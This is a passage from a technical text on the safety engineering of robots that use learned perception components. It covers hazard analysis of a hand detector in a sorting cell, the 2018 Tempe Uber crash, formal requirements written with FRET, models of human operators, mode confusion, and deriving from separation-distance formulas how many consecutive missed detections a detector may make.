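The analysis inside the model is weaker. For a network that extracts features imprecisely, HILLS gives too few layers as the cause and more layers as the remedy. For wrong outputs, it gives a badly chosen training setting as a possible cause. This is general advice about neural networks and would also apply to a detector that finds every glove. It cannot explain why this network gives a low score to this image. Adding more levels to the method is unlikely to help, because guide words describe deviations from a stated purpose, and the layers of a trained network have no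 separately stated purposes. Qi and colleagues allow analysts who have dealt with all the hazards at higher levels to skip this one.

### Harm from an accurate output

HAZOP-like methods look for deviations, but an output can do harm without deviating from anything. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, classify the ways in which a learned component's output can contribute to a hazard. They ask whether the output is accurate or in error, and whether it is expected or unexpected. Expected performance is what the developers required and saw when they validated the model. Unexpected performance is something they neither anticipated nor saw there. The combinations give four modes:

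| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A lane-keeping system correctly locates old lane markings that road workers have removed, and the car leaves its lane | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane |
| **Unexpected** | A drone banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, a manoeuvre that training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both to bank right | A detector overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

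The classification depends on distinguishing the limits for accuracy, failure and safety. An output is accurate if its error stays within a stated bound, and it has failed if the error exceeds what the requirement allows. Its safety depends on a different threshold, which comes from the system around the component. A 20-centimetre error in a hand's estimated position may be safe when the arm is two metres away, but a two-centimetre error may be unsafe when the hand is beside the gripper.

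It is debatable whether the lane-keeping output is accurate. The system correctly finds the painted line, but the line no longer marks a lane, so anyone who defines the task as finding the lane would call the output wrong. The same doubt arises with the forearm across the belt. If the labels end at the wrist, "no hand" is the correct output, but the robot's arm still hits the operator. More training on those labels would not help, and a test against them would count the frame as a success. This kind of harm comes from a bad definition, which the team has to change.

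Smith and colleagues recommend different remedies for expected and unexpected modes. Developers can often prevent expected modes by including the dangerous conditions in the training and test data. Unexpected modes require protection while the system runs, such as monitors that detect outputs beyond safe bounds, or a second component that works differently. The classification is meant as a guide to thinking, not a complete list, and it does not cover interactions with other components.

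### Errors of the hand detector

The following table covers six errors of the hand detector. Two rows assume a slightly more complex work cell. In the "wrong position" row, the detector also outputs the hand's position, and the controller stops the arm only when the hand is on the arm's half of the belt. In the last row, the controller slows the arm when the detector's score is close to the threshold.

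| Detector error | Harmless when | Leads to a hazard when | Controller step that passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hand | The arm is at the far end of the belt and the next frame finds the hand | The gripper is coming down beside the hand | Lets the arm move on "no hand" |
| False hand | The gripper is empty and the arm loses a tenth of a second | The gripper holds a part loosely, and the sudden stop throws it towards the operator | Brakes hard on "hand" |
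| Output 0.4 seconds late | The arm has already stopped and the hand is lying still | The hand moves towards the gripper at one metre a second and covers 40 centimetres | Uses the last output until a new one arrives |
| Flickering output | The hand is far from the arm, which only jerks | The hand rests beside the gripper, and the arm jerks closer at every "no hand" | Restarts the arm after a single "no hand" |
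| Wrong position | The estimate is off but on the correct half of the belt | A hand near the middle appears to be on the other half, and the arm swings into it | Ignores hands on the other half |
| Confident output on an unfamiliar scene | A new kind of box passes, the score is near zero, and there is indeed no hand | The operator wears a new kind of glove, and the score is near zero in every frame | Slows the arm only for scores near the threshold |

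The last column is often the easiest place to intervene. A gentler stop removes the danger in the second row without any change to the detector. For flickering, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* recommends changing a decision only after several consistent results in a row. The sorting cell should apply this rule only to restarting the arm. If the controller waits for ten "no hand" outputs in a row before it restarts the arm, flickering delays work by a second. If it also waits for ten "hand" outputs in a row before it stops the arm, a flickering output never stops the arm, even when a hand is present.

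SHARD's guide words omission, commission, late and value lead fairly directly to four of the rows. Flickering has no guide word of its own. The MammoBot team found it under "commission", but another team might not. A confident error on an unfamiliar scene looks just like a missed hand if only the output is considered. It should have its own row because the safeguard for uncertain cases never activates and the error may last as long as the glove is in use.

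### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, unlike the pedestrian in dark clothes, who was missed. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never classified her as a pedestrian.

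A changing label does little harm if the object is a parked van, but it was dangerous in Tempe because of how later steps in the software used it. The software used the label to predict the object's path, so it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. The design did not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing, so even the correct label might not have been enough.

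The car's software recognised only 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. It then held back emergency action for one second, a delay the developers had added because of false alarms. Waiting for ten "hand" outputs in the sorting cell is the same mistake.

An analyst with a list of guide words might have found some of this in advance. Applying "no" to the assumption "pedestrians cross at crossings" gives the missing case, but only if someone had written the assumption down. An STPA would also have included the human operator, whose task was to watch the road and take over. The safety board said the probable cause was her failure to do so because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. The software's warning came about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to act on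 it. A full account of the accident therefore has to cover the operator's role, the late warning and Uber's procedures as well as the software's changing labels.

### Ratings without frequencies

The results of all these methods depend heavily on who applies them. Guiochet acknowledges that analysts may interpret a guide word differently, but argues that this hardly matters as long as they eventually identify all the hazards. This is reasonable when two analysts reach the same hazard by different routes. However, nobody can confirm that a team has found every hazard, and Guiochet agrees that no single method finds them all.

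Ratings also depend on the analysts. In the dressing robot's register, a user request that the robot ignores is a medium hazard and one that it receives late is a high hazard, although it is hard to see why a delay should be worse. The MammoBot team gave both errors the highest level when the request was to stop. Neither team based its ratings on measured injuries. The ratings are useful for deciding what to fix first, but they are too coarse to determine how good a detector has to be.

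A hazard table also leaves out how often anything happens. The sorting cell's table shows that flickering beside the gripper is dangerous, but not whether the operator would encounter it once a shift or once in ten years. Qi and colleagues propose adding probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects and gives the probability of each link. Their example uses illustrative numbers, and they expect experts to supply the real ones. For the detector, a team could instead measure some of these probabilities if it records the situation in which each error occurs.

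## Writing requirements and assumptions about people formally

A hazard analysis produces requirements in ordinary English, such as that a dressing robot must stop when it loses track of the user. "Stop" could mean halting the arms at once or letting them finish the current movement. To write the requirement in a formal notation, engineers must choose one meaning, and software can then check whether a model of the robot satisfies it. The same notation can express assumptions about the environment, including what people will do, although these are much harder to get right.

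### One sentence in three notations

Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually, or by some deadline. Linear temporal logic (LTL), one of the simpler versions, treats time as a series of ticks. At each tick, a statement such as "the arms are at rest" is either true or false. **G** *p* means that *p* holds now and at every later tick, **X** *p* means that *p* holds at the next tick, and **F** *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later tick. A range can be added to set a time limit, so **F**<sub>[0,30]</sub> *p* means that *p* holds within 30 time units.

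Such formulas soon become hard to read. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) therefore lets engineers write in FRETISH, a restricted English with fixed slots, and generates the formula from it. Every FRETISH sentence names a component, contains the word "shall" and gives a response. The writer can add when the requirement applies, what triggers it, how soon the response must come and with what probability. Chakraborty and colleagues used FRET on the dressing robot's requirements, and the one about tracking looks like this:

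| Notation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| English | When the robot loses track of the user, it stops |
| FRETISH | `Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped` |
| LTL | $\mathbf{G}\big((\neg L \wedge \mathbf{X}L) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}M\big) \wedge (L \rightarrow M)$ |

In the formula, *L* means that the robot has lost track of the user, and *M* means that it has stopped moving. The part before the second "and" sign covers normal operation. If *L* is false now and true at the next tick, *M* must be true at that next tick. The last part covers the first tick, which has no predecessor. If the robot starts up without tracking the user, it must start at rest.

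The formula is weaker than the English sentence seems to be. It applies only at the tick when tracking fails. One tick later the robot may move again, even if tracking is still missing. Other requirements might prevent this. If the sentence said "whenever" instead of "upon", the formula would be **G**(*L* → *M*), which requires the robot to stay still for as long as tracking is missing.

The word "immediately" also needs care, because in FRETISH it means at the same tick as the trigger. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this does not establish a zero delay in the physical robot. In the sorting cell, the arm needs up to 0.3 seconds to halt. If a tick lasts 0.1 seconds, the arm cannot be at rest in the tick when the stop command arrives, but if a tick lasts one second, the same arm may satisfy the requirement. It is better to split the requirement in two. The first part, that the software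 issues the stop command in the same tick as the trigger, belongs in the specification S. The second, that the arm comes to rest within three 0.1-second ticks of the command, is a fact about the brakes and belongs in E.

Another of the dressing requirements includes a probability. Whenever a collision between robot and user threatens, the robot "shall with probability ≥ 0.9 immediately satisfy" the condition that it has detected the collision. For such sentences FRET generates a formula in a probabilistic relative of LTL, called PCTL*:

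$$P_{\geq 1}\big[\mathbf{G}\,(C \rightarrow P_{\geq 0.9}[D])\big]$$

*C* means that a collision threatens, and *D* means that the robot has detected it. The outer *P* means that the part in brackets holds with probability 1. The formula is intended to mean that at every tick when a collision threatens, the robot has at least a 90% chance of detecting it.

Under the standard definition of PCTL*, however, the formula requires the robot to detect every threatening collision. *D* is either true or false in any single state, so its probability there is 1 or 0, and a probability of at least 0.9 has to be 1. Writing *P*<sub>≥0.9</sub>[**X** *D*], which requires a probability of at least 0.9 that detection occurs at the next tick, would restore the tolerance. The difference is easy to overlook because both formulas are grammatical and look reasonable.

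An engineer using the corrected formula must still decide what counts as one occasion, because "a high level of accuracy" could apply to each frame or to each reach across the belt. If the sorting cell's detector had to find a hand with probability 0.9 in each frame, it could miss 180 of the 1,800 frames an hour that contain one. If it had to detect each reach with probability 0.9, it could miss one reach in ten from start to finish, which is far more dangerous.

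### From 146 requirements to 117

Chakraborty and colleagues started from the 146 requirements in English, which three of the four researchers had helped to derive in earlier work. Over ten weeks, two researchers translated them into FRETISH, drawing on about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. An expert on FRET checked each translation. The team ended up with 117 unique formal requirements.

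The number fell because requirements from different hazards sometimes described the same behaviour. For example, the English requirement for the hazard of a user obstructing the robot's path combined tracking the user, a warning at a boundary and an emergency stop, so the researchers split it into three. One of the three was identical to a requirement from a different stage of dressing, which says that the robot pauses and reminds the user to keep still when it detects a potential collision. The researchers kept the links to both hazards so that an engineer changing the requirement later can find everything that depends on it.

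Two different requirements can also become identical when translation drops part of their meaning. One requirement is that the robot must listen for the user's speech while it gives audio feedback, and another is that it must stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both were translated into the same formula, which covers only what happens after the robot has detected speech, so the obligation to listen was lost. For a learned component, that obligation is the more important of the two, because detecting speech is the part that can go wrong.

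Of the 117 requirements, 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before", together 70.1% of the total. Only ten give a time limit with "within". Earlier case studies with FRET mostly used "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". The difference fits a dressing robot, which has to react to a person and carry out its steps in the right order. These counts come from a single robot, though, and the pattern may not hold for others.

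One requirement is that the robot dresses the user correctly before the task counts as complete, but a robot that never completes the task also satisfies it, because "before" does not require completion. Four requirements have no timing, and FRET interprets these as "eventually", so a robot that responds an hour later still complies. A reviewer who sees only the English version would probably miss both problems.

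Writing the requirements formally meant replacing vague words with numbers. "A high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9, and "in a timely manner" became 30 seconds in a requirement about corrective action and five ticks in another. The numbers came from the expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. This is a sensible way to get a first value, but it doesn't show that the value is safe. Thirty seconds may be fine if the jacket has slipped to the floor but far too long if a sleeve is pulling on someone's shoulder.

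Chakraborty and colleagues state that FRET exposes such gaps but cannot determine the right bound. The result may look better founded than it is, since a reader might question "high" but accept 0.9. To justify the number, an engineer would have to start from how often the whole system can be allowed to hurt someone.

### Requirements that no robot could meet together

Requirements that make sense on their own may still contradict one another. A set of requirements is realisable if some machine could satisfy them all, whatever inputs it receives. To check this, FRET splits the set into groups of related requirements and passes them to Kind 2, a model checker (a program that searches a model's possible behaviours for violations).

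Kind 2 found one clear contradiction in the dressing requirements. If a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must confirm it immediately. If a spoken command is incomplete or masked by background noise, the robot must use more than one channel of communication before confirming it. When a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot cannot meet both requirements, because it must confirm immediately but also use those channels first. The researchers proposed dropping the immediate confirmation and repeated the check, but they do not report whether any conflicts remained.

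Most of the other failures concerned the first tick, where four groups of safety requirements were unrealisable. Similar errors appeared in three of the other five categories. The requirements did not include enough assumptions about the robot's starting state. In the sorting cell, the equivalent would be a rule that the arm is always at rest when a hand is within reach, with no assumption about the state at power-on. If the operator's hand is already on the belt and the arm is still swinging from before a power cut, no software can satisfy the rule at that instant.

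The check was also incomplete. Kind 2 timed out on two groups of safety requirements and several groups in a different category, and it terminated unexpectedly on another group of safety requirements. The researchers checked each category separately, so they would have missed a conflict between, say, a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

FRET also drops probabilities before it checks realisability, so a requirement to do something with probability above 0.9 becomes a requirement to do it every time. The stricter requirements can conflict where the original ones, which permit some failures, might not. The check also does not test whether a detector can reach 0.9. If the engineers declare "a collision threatens" as an input, the check assumes a machine that can read this input directly and so report every collision. A real robot has to infer it from pixel values and other sensor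 readings. A realisable set of requirements is therefore free of contradictions, but a camera and a neural network may still be unable to meet it.

### Putting a person into the model

To prove properties of a robot working beside a person, engineers must also specify what the person might do. If they allow any behaviour, the operator may push a hand under the gripper in the last hundredth of a second, too late for any controller to prevent contact. If they allow only correct behaviour, the proof covers only an operator who never makes a mistake. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) describes assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that the system behaves correctly as long as its input satisfies a stated assumption. If the person violates the assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. In Jackson's entailment, the assumption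 about the person's behaviour is part of E.

The simplest way to write such an assumption is a task model, which breaks a job down into elementary actions and describes how to do it correctly. The analyst then adds possible mistakes to the model. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, reviews several lists of human errors, among them Hollnagel's eight simple forms, which include leaving out an action, doing it too early or too late, and swapping the order of two actions. A model checker can then search for a sequence of actions that ends in harm. *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Coll. Robotic App* reports that adding operator errors to a formal model of a collaborative robot task revealed previously unrecognised hazards. If the search finds no harmful sequence, this proves that the model contains none, but only for the mistakes in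 the list. The search also treats common and very rare errors alike, and Askarpour suggests attaching probabilities to them.

Cognitive models represent why people act as they do. ACT-R, for example, simulates perception, memory and the choice of the next action. According to Askarpour, such models can represent over-trust or lack of trust in a robot, which a list of slips can't. But ACT-R has no formal definition that a verification tool could use directly. Someone has to translate it, leaving out much of the detail to keep the number of possible states small enough to search. Existing translations are specific to the cases they were written for. SOAR, another cognitive model, performs only one operation at a time, so its simulated person cannot signal to the robot while walking towards it.

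A third approach gives up certainty and calculates how likely an outcome is. In Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, a mobile robot leads a patient along a hospital corridor. The patient's fatigue *F* runs from 0 (rested) to 1 (exhausted) and depends on the time *t* since the patient began to walk or rest:

$$F(t) = \begin{cases} 1 - e^{-\lambda t} & \text{while walking} \\ e^{-\mu t} & \text{while resting} \end{cases}$$

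With both rates set to 0.005 per second, about 15 minutes of uninterrupted walking exhausts the patient. The robot starts and stops at random, regardless of the patient's fatigue. The query is the probability that, within a given time, the patient passes out while the robot is moving. This probability is negligible for the first five minutes and above 90% after two hours. The patient usually lasts longer than 15 minutes because the robot's stops give them some rest.

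The tool estimates this probability by statistical model checking. It simulates many runs, checks whether the patient passed out in each, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. It does not check every possible behaviour, so it may miss a dangerous but very rare sequence.

*Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach. Recovery now starts from the fatigue the person has built up, and the rates vary between people. The model also includes six of Hollnagel's eight forms of error, such as ignoring the robot's instructions or coming too close to it. A designer can compare an inattentive person with an inexperienced one by changing how likely each error is. If the designer guesses these likelihoods, the estimate may look precise but is no more reliable than the guesses. The framework covers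 mobile service robots and explicitly excludes industrial arms.

Experts on human behaviour often can't write automata or formulas. *RoboScene* (Hendry, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) offers them sequence diagrams, which show people and devices as vertical lines and the messages between them as arrows. The expert can give a reaction time as a range and draw separate diagrams for, say, a fatigued and an attentive pilot. Software translates the diagrams into a process algebra, a mathematical notation for systems that run side by side, and a model checker covers every reaction time within the ranges.

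In one example, a search-and-rescue drone's search had to end within 170 time units after the drone started to follow its flight plan. The first check failed because the model of the drone's software set no limits on how long its steps could take. After domain experts supplied these limits, the requirement held for the ideal operator, the fatigued one and the one under pressure. The source analysis of 121 tasks had not recorded how long people take to decide, so a human-factors engineer provided ranges for these times. The proof depends on those ranges and does not cover an operator who takes longer than the maximum.

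A computer can also learn the model of the person. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, did this for a driver, simulated in ACT-R, who follows another car. A learning algorithm presented the simulated driver with four levels of distance to the car ahead, measured in seconds, and built a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions that reproduced the driver's responses. A second program treated the situation as a game between driver and automation and computed a strategy that keeps the car from overtaking the one in front. Depending on the danger, the automation accepts the driver's choice, gives a hint or brakes.

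The strategy's guarantee holds if the driver behaves like the 13-state machine. But the machine is a simplified copy of a simulated driver and, unlike people, always responds the same way to the same history. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose to feed the strategy's failures back into the learning process, but they have not yet done so or tested the strategy with real drivers.

For the sorting cell, the five approaches would answer rather different questions:

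| Model of the operator | Question it could answer | What the answer takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Task steps with inserted mistakes | Can any listed mistake lead to contact with the moving arm? | The list contains the mistakes that matter |
| Cognitive model | Why might the operator stop watching the arm? | The psychological theory is right, and the translation keeps what matters |
| Automata with probabilities | How likely is contact during a shift? | The rates of error and fatigue are right |
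| Timed sequence diagrams | Does the operator always withdraw in time, for any reaction time in the range? | Nobody is slower than the range allows |
| Machine learned from a simulated person | Is there a control strategy that always avoids contact? | The operator behaves like the learned machine |

For a first analysis, a list of task steps with inserted mistakes seems the best way to model people, because an engineer can check the list against what operators do. Probabilities are worth adding once someone has measured them.

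### When the operator misreads the arm

Some accidents happen even though both the machine and the person follow their own rules. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. *Maintaining Families of Rigorous Requirements for Embedded Software Systems* (Bredereke, 2007) gives this probable explanation. The pilots wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute. This is mode confusion, in which the machine's observed behaviour does not match the person's mental model of it.

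Bredereke turns this into a formal definition. Let REQ be the machine's required behaviour and REQ<sub>M</sub> the person's mental model of it. People know the machine only through their senses, so let SENSE convert real events into perceived ones, and let SENSE<sub>M</sub> be what people believe about their own senses. Then the person is safe from surprise if

$$\text{SENSE}_M(\text{REQ}_M) \sqsubseteq \text{SENSE}(\text{REQ})$$

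The symbol stands for refinement, which means that the machine, as the person perceives it, does nothing the mental model rules out and everything it requires. Mode confusion is a violation of this relation in safety-relevant behaviour.

Bredereke derives four causes from the definition. The person may have learned the wrong rules, simplified them wrongly when concentrating on safety, failed to notice an event, or lost track of the current mode. The surprise can come long after the mistake. In one of his examples, the person's model and the machine diverge at the second input but produce the same outputs until the fourth.

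The operator who reaches in just as the paused sorting arm restarts is experiencing mode confusion. This mistake is more likely if the arm also stops after each batch to wait for a button press, because the two states look the same. Bredereke recommends checking that the user can observe every safety-relevant event, and a lamp that shows "paused" would help considerably here.

A robot's appearance can also create false expectations. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, argue that people would expect a robot with a head and eyes to look towards a source of danger. If the eyes are only decoration, a person may conclude from the robot's calm gaze that nothing is wrong.

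A learned component adds a difficulty that Bredereke's aircraft examples do not have. An operator who believes "the arm stops whenever I reach in" has the wrong mental model if the detector ever misses a hand for long enough that the arm does not stop. The model becomes correct if the operator instead believes "the arm usually stops", because the definition of mode confusion allows the machine to do either when the person knows that either may happen. Telling operators about the misses therefore removes the mode confusion, but it does not improve the detector, and the arm can still hit them. Avoiding mode confusion is worthwhile, but a limit on misses is still needed.

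### An assumption about the sorting-arm operator

The hazard analysis of the sorting cell relied on an assumption that the operator withdraws the hand when the arm starts to move. It is possible to write this down precisely. Let a tick last 0.1 seconds. Let *start* be true at the tick when the arm starts to move, *hand* whenever a hand is within its reach, and *rest* whenever it stands still. The assumption is then

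$$\mathbf{G}\big((\textit{start} \wedge \textit{hand}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,6]}(\neg\textit{hand}\ \mathbf{W}\ \textit{rest})\big)$$

The operator **W**, "weak until", means that the condition on its left holds until the one on its right does, or forever if that never happens. The formula means that if the arm starts while a hand is within reach, the hand is out of the way within 0.6 seconds and stays out until the arm is at rest again.

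Suppose also that the arm always lifts before it swings, so that it cannot touch a hand on the belt until at least 0.8 seconds after it starts. Now consider the case where the arm starts because the detector has missed a gloved hand. By the assumption, the hand is gone after 0.6 seconds. The arm arrives after 0.8 seconds at the earliest and touches nothing. The argument makes no use of the detector, so it works even if the detector misses the hand in every frame. (It does not cover a hand that enters while the arm is already moving.)

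Fatigue can make the assumption false. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rested operator needs 0.5 seconds to withdraw and an exhausted one needs a full second, with the time rising linearly with *F*. Suppose also that *F* follows Lestingi and colleagues' formula for walking, but at a much slower rate of 0.1 per hour. After about 2.2 hours without a break, the operator needs more than 0.6 seconds, so the proof no longer applies, although its logic is still valid. The operator isn't in danger yet, since even after eight hours withdrawal takes about 0.78 seconds, just under the 0.8 seconds that the arm needs. An engineer could make the proof apply again by assuming 0.78 seconds, but that would leave a margin of only 0.02 seconds, and nobody knows the numbers that exactly. Slowing the lift or requiring a break would be better.

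The assumption is harder to repair when it fails because the operator's trust has grown. An operator who has come to rely on the arm to stop may leave the hand where it is, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people generally become less cautious as they get used to a machine. Extending the time limit doesn't make the assumption true again, because the operator is no longer reacting at all. The assumption was meant to protect the operator from the detector's misses, but a better detector probably makes it more likely to fail, since rarer misses give the operator less reason to be careful.

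Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend monitoring assumptions while the system runs, so that the robot can stop or switch to a safe mode when one fails. In the sorting cell, the monitor would have to detect when a hand is within reach. If it relies on the same detector, it will report no violation in frames where the detector misses a hand. It needs a different kind of sensor, such as a light barrier along the edge of the belt. The barrier could record how long hands stay after the arm starts, and the controller could slow the arm when these times approach 0.6 seconds.

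## Working back from a safety target to a limit on the component

If the light barrier that monitors the operator also stopped the arm, failing to detect a hand would no longer lead to contact, and the specification could allow the detector many more misses. The limit therefore depends on what the designer makes the learned component responsible for. Published designs often leave this reasoning out. The 2020 review *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment*, by Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre, found it often unclear how the safeguards in studies of collaborative robots follow from a hazard analysis.

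### Choosing what stops the arm

In the conventional design, a sensor with no learned parts stops the arm, and the learned component only helps with the task, for instance by recognising the parts on the belt. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical version. A laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a warning field around that. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. If the protective field ended one metre from the robot and the warning field ended at two metres, the robot would move at half speed with the person 1.5 metres away.

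In this design, an error by the learned component can put a part in the wrong bin but can't keep the arm moving towards a hand. The designer can also follow established rules for the sensor. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for robot cells, sets minimum reliability grades for specific safety functions. The 2011 edition named one general grade and allowed deviations from it.

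A light curtain must leave enough space and time for the arm to stop before a hand reaches it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the minimum distance as the approach speed times the total stopping time, plus an allowance for how far a hand gets through the beams before it interrupts one. The approach speed for a reaching hand is 2.0 metres a second. The sorting arm takes 0.3 seconds to halt, so even a curtain that reacts instantly must stand more than 0.6 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach, and the edge of the belt may be closer than that.

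Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, show how much cautious rules can slow a robot's work. Their standard controller assumes that the person keeps approaching at 1.6 metres a second. With their settings, its formula holds the arm still whenever the person is within 0.49 metres. In 15,000 seconds of simulated pick-and-place work, it completed 41 laps, at 15% of normal speed on average. A controller that also used the person's measured acceleration completed 994 laps. But that controller could also leave its path to avoid the person, which the standard one could not, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of better prediction alone.

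Even with a conventional sensor, the robot still has to stop in time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* proposes a light curtain for a humanoid robot, whose stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride. Nobody has certified how the robot stops, and it may also be walking towards the curtain.

The alternative is to rely on the learned component for part of the protection. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, tried this with an arm that tightens screws on an engine block while a person works on the same block. Neural networks located the person in images from a depth camera, and the arm slowed when the person came too close. The networks could distinguish parts of the body, while laser scanners cannot tell a person from any other moving object. The best network cut the cycle time by more than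 15% compared with a laser scanner, and by up to 35% compared with an arm that needed no sensor because it always moved slowly enough to keep contact within the limits for force and pressure.

The experiment had one participant, one task and ten repetitions per method, and Bricher and Müller state that their system is not a certified safety system. One of the networks did not detect the person at all in certain poses. A company that chooses this design gains some speed but has to show that such misses are rare enough.

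The choice between a conventional sensor and a learned detector is becoming less stark. Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have begun to sell certified sensors that track people in real time, and their own set-up checks the camera's estimate of the person's position against a radar-camera sensor. For a sorting cell with one camera and one network, though, a conventional sensor seems the better default wherever there is room for it. The derivation below assumes that the company instead lets the hand detector stop the arm.

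### The distance needed to stop

The protective separation distance is the least distance between person and moving robot that still lets the robot stop before contact. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

*S<sub>h</sub>* is how far the person moves until the robot is at rest. *S<sub>r</sub>* is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S<sub>s</sub>* is how far it moves while braking. *C* is how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and the two *Z* terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted the formulas for this distance in Annex L, which is binding.

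For the sorting arm, suppose the hand approaches at 1.6 metres a second and the arm at 0.5. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds, the stopping time is 0.3 seconds, and the three allowances add up to 0.20 metres.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand's movement, *S<sub>h</sub>* | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.640 m |
| Arm's movement before braking, *S<sub>r</sub>* | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.050 m |
| Arm's movement while braking, *S<sub>s</sub>* | ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.075 m |
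| Allowances, *C* + *Z<sub>d</sub>* + *Z<sub>r</sub>* | | 0.200 m |
| Protective separation distance, *S<sub>p</sub>* | | 0.965 m |

The factor of one half is there because an arm that brakes evenly moves at half its initial speed on average. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* simplifies the formula in the same way. If the arm brakes unevenly, the engineer should use a measured stopping distance instead.

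Two thirds of the total comes from the hand, so the assumed hand speed matters more than anything about the robot. Sources differ on what speed to assume. According to Bricher and Müller, a system that does not measure the person's speed must assume 1.6 metres a second when the person is more than half a metre away and 2.0 when closer. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, which uses a different standard, gives 1.6 for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8, on the grounds that its workspace is small. With that paper's other values and constant deceleration, the distance is about 0.35 metres, but a hand speed of 1.6 metres a second would increase it to about 0.53.

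The distance depends on the whole installed cell, so the same arm with a slower computer or a different tool needs a different distance. ISO (2025) makes a related point in the introduction to the new edition, which avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative.

### How many misses in a row

The formula has no term for a sensor failing to detect a hand in its view. Bricher and Müller recorded how often their networks failed to detect the person, but kept this separate from the distance calculation. To derive a limit on missed detections, the engineer has to add them to the formula.

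Suppose the camera now watches a stop zone that extends 1.40 metres from the moving arm, and the detector outputs "hand" when a hand is anywhere inside it. The arm needs 0.965 metres, which leaves a spare margin of 0.435 metres. Each missed frame delays the stop command by 0.1 seconds, during which hand and arm approach each other by (1.6 + 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.21 metres. Two misses in a row use 0.42 metres of the margin, which is just tolerable. Three use 0.63 metres, so the arm may hit the hand. The limit on the detector is then:

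*Whenever a hand enters the stop zone while the arm is moving, the detector outputs "hand" in at least one of the first three frames that show it.*

This limit concerns runs of misses, which average recall (the share of frames containing a hand in which the detector finds it) does not measure. Suppose two detectors each miss 18 of 1,800 frames containing a hand, giving both a recall of 99%. If one detector's misses are all isolated, it never breaks the limit, while the other may break it six times if its misses come in six runs of three. A detector that repeatedly misses two frames and then finds the hand in the next would satisfy the limit with a recall of only 33%.

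The figure of two is sensitive to the details of the cell. Each variation below changes one detail and keeps the stop zone at 1.40 metres.

| Change | Distance needed | Spare margin | Used per missed frame | Misses in a row tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.965 m | 0.435 m | 0.21 m | 2 |
| The software takes another 0.1 s | 1.175 m | 0.225 m | 0.21 m | 1 |
| The hand moves at 2.0 m/s | 1.125 m | 0.275 m | 0.25 m | 1 |
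| The camera takes 20 frames a second | 0.860 m | 0.540 m | 0.105 m | 5 |
| The arm moves at 0.25 m/s and stops in 0.15 s | 0.644 m | 0.756 m | 0.185 m | 4 |

In the worst case, waiting for the next frame (the second row) uses up the whole reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The original sum therefore leaves no time for computation, although the earlier specification of the cell gave the software up to 0.1 seconds for it. Bricher and Müller observed the same effect when they triggered their system with a flashing lamp. The delay was longest when the lamp flashed just after the camera had captured an image. They used the longest delay they measured in five minutes, but a safety function needs the worst case, which may be longer.

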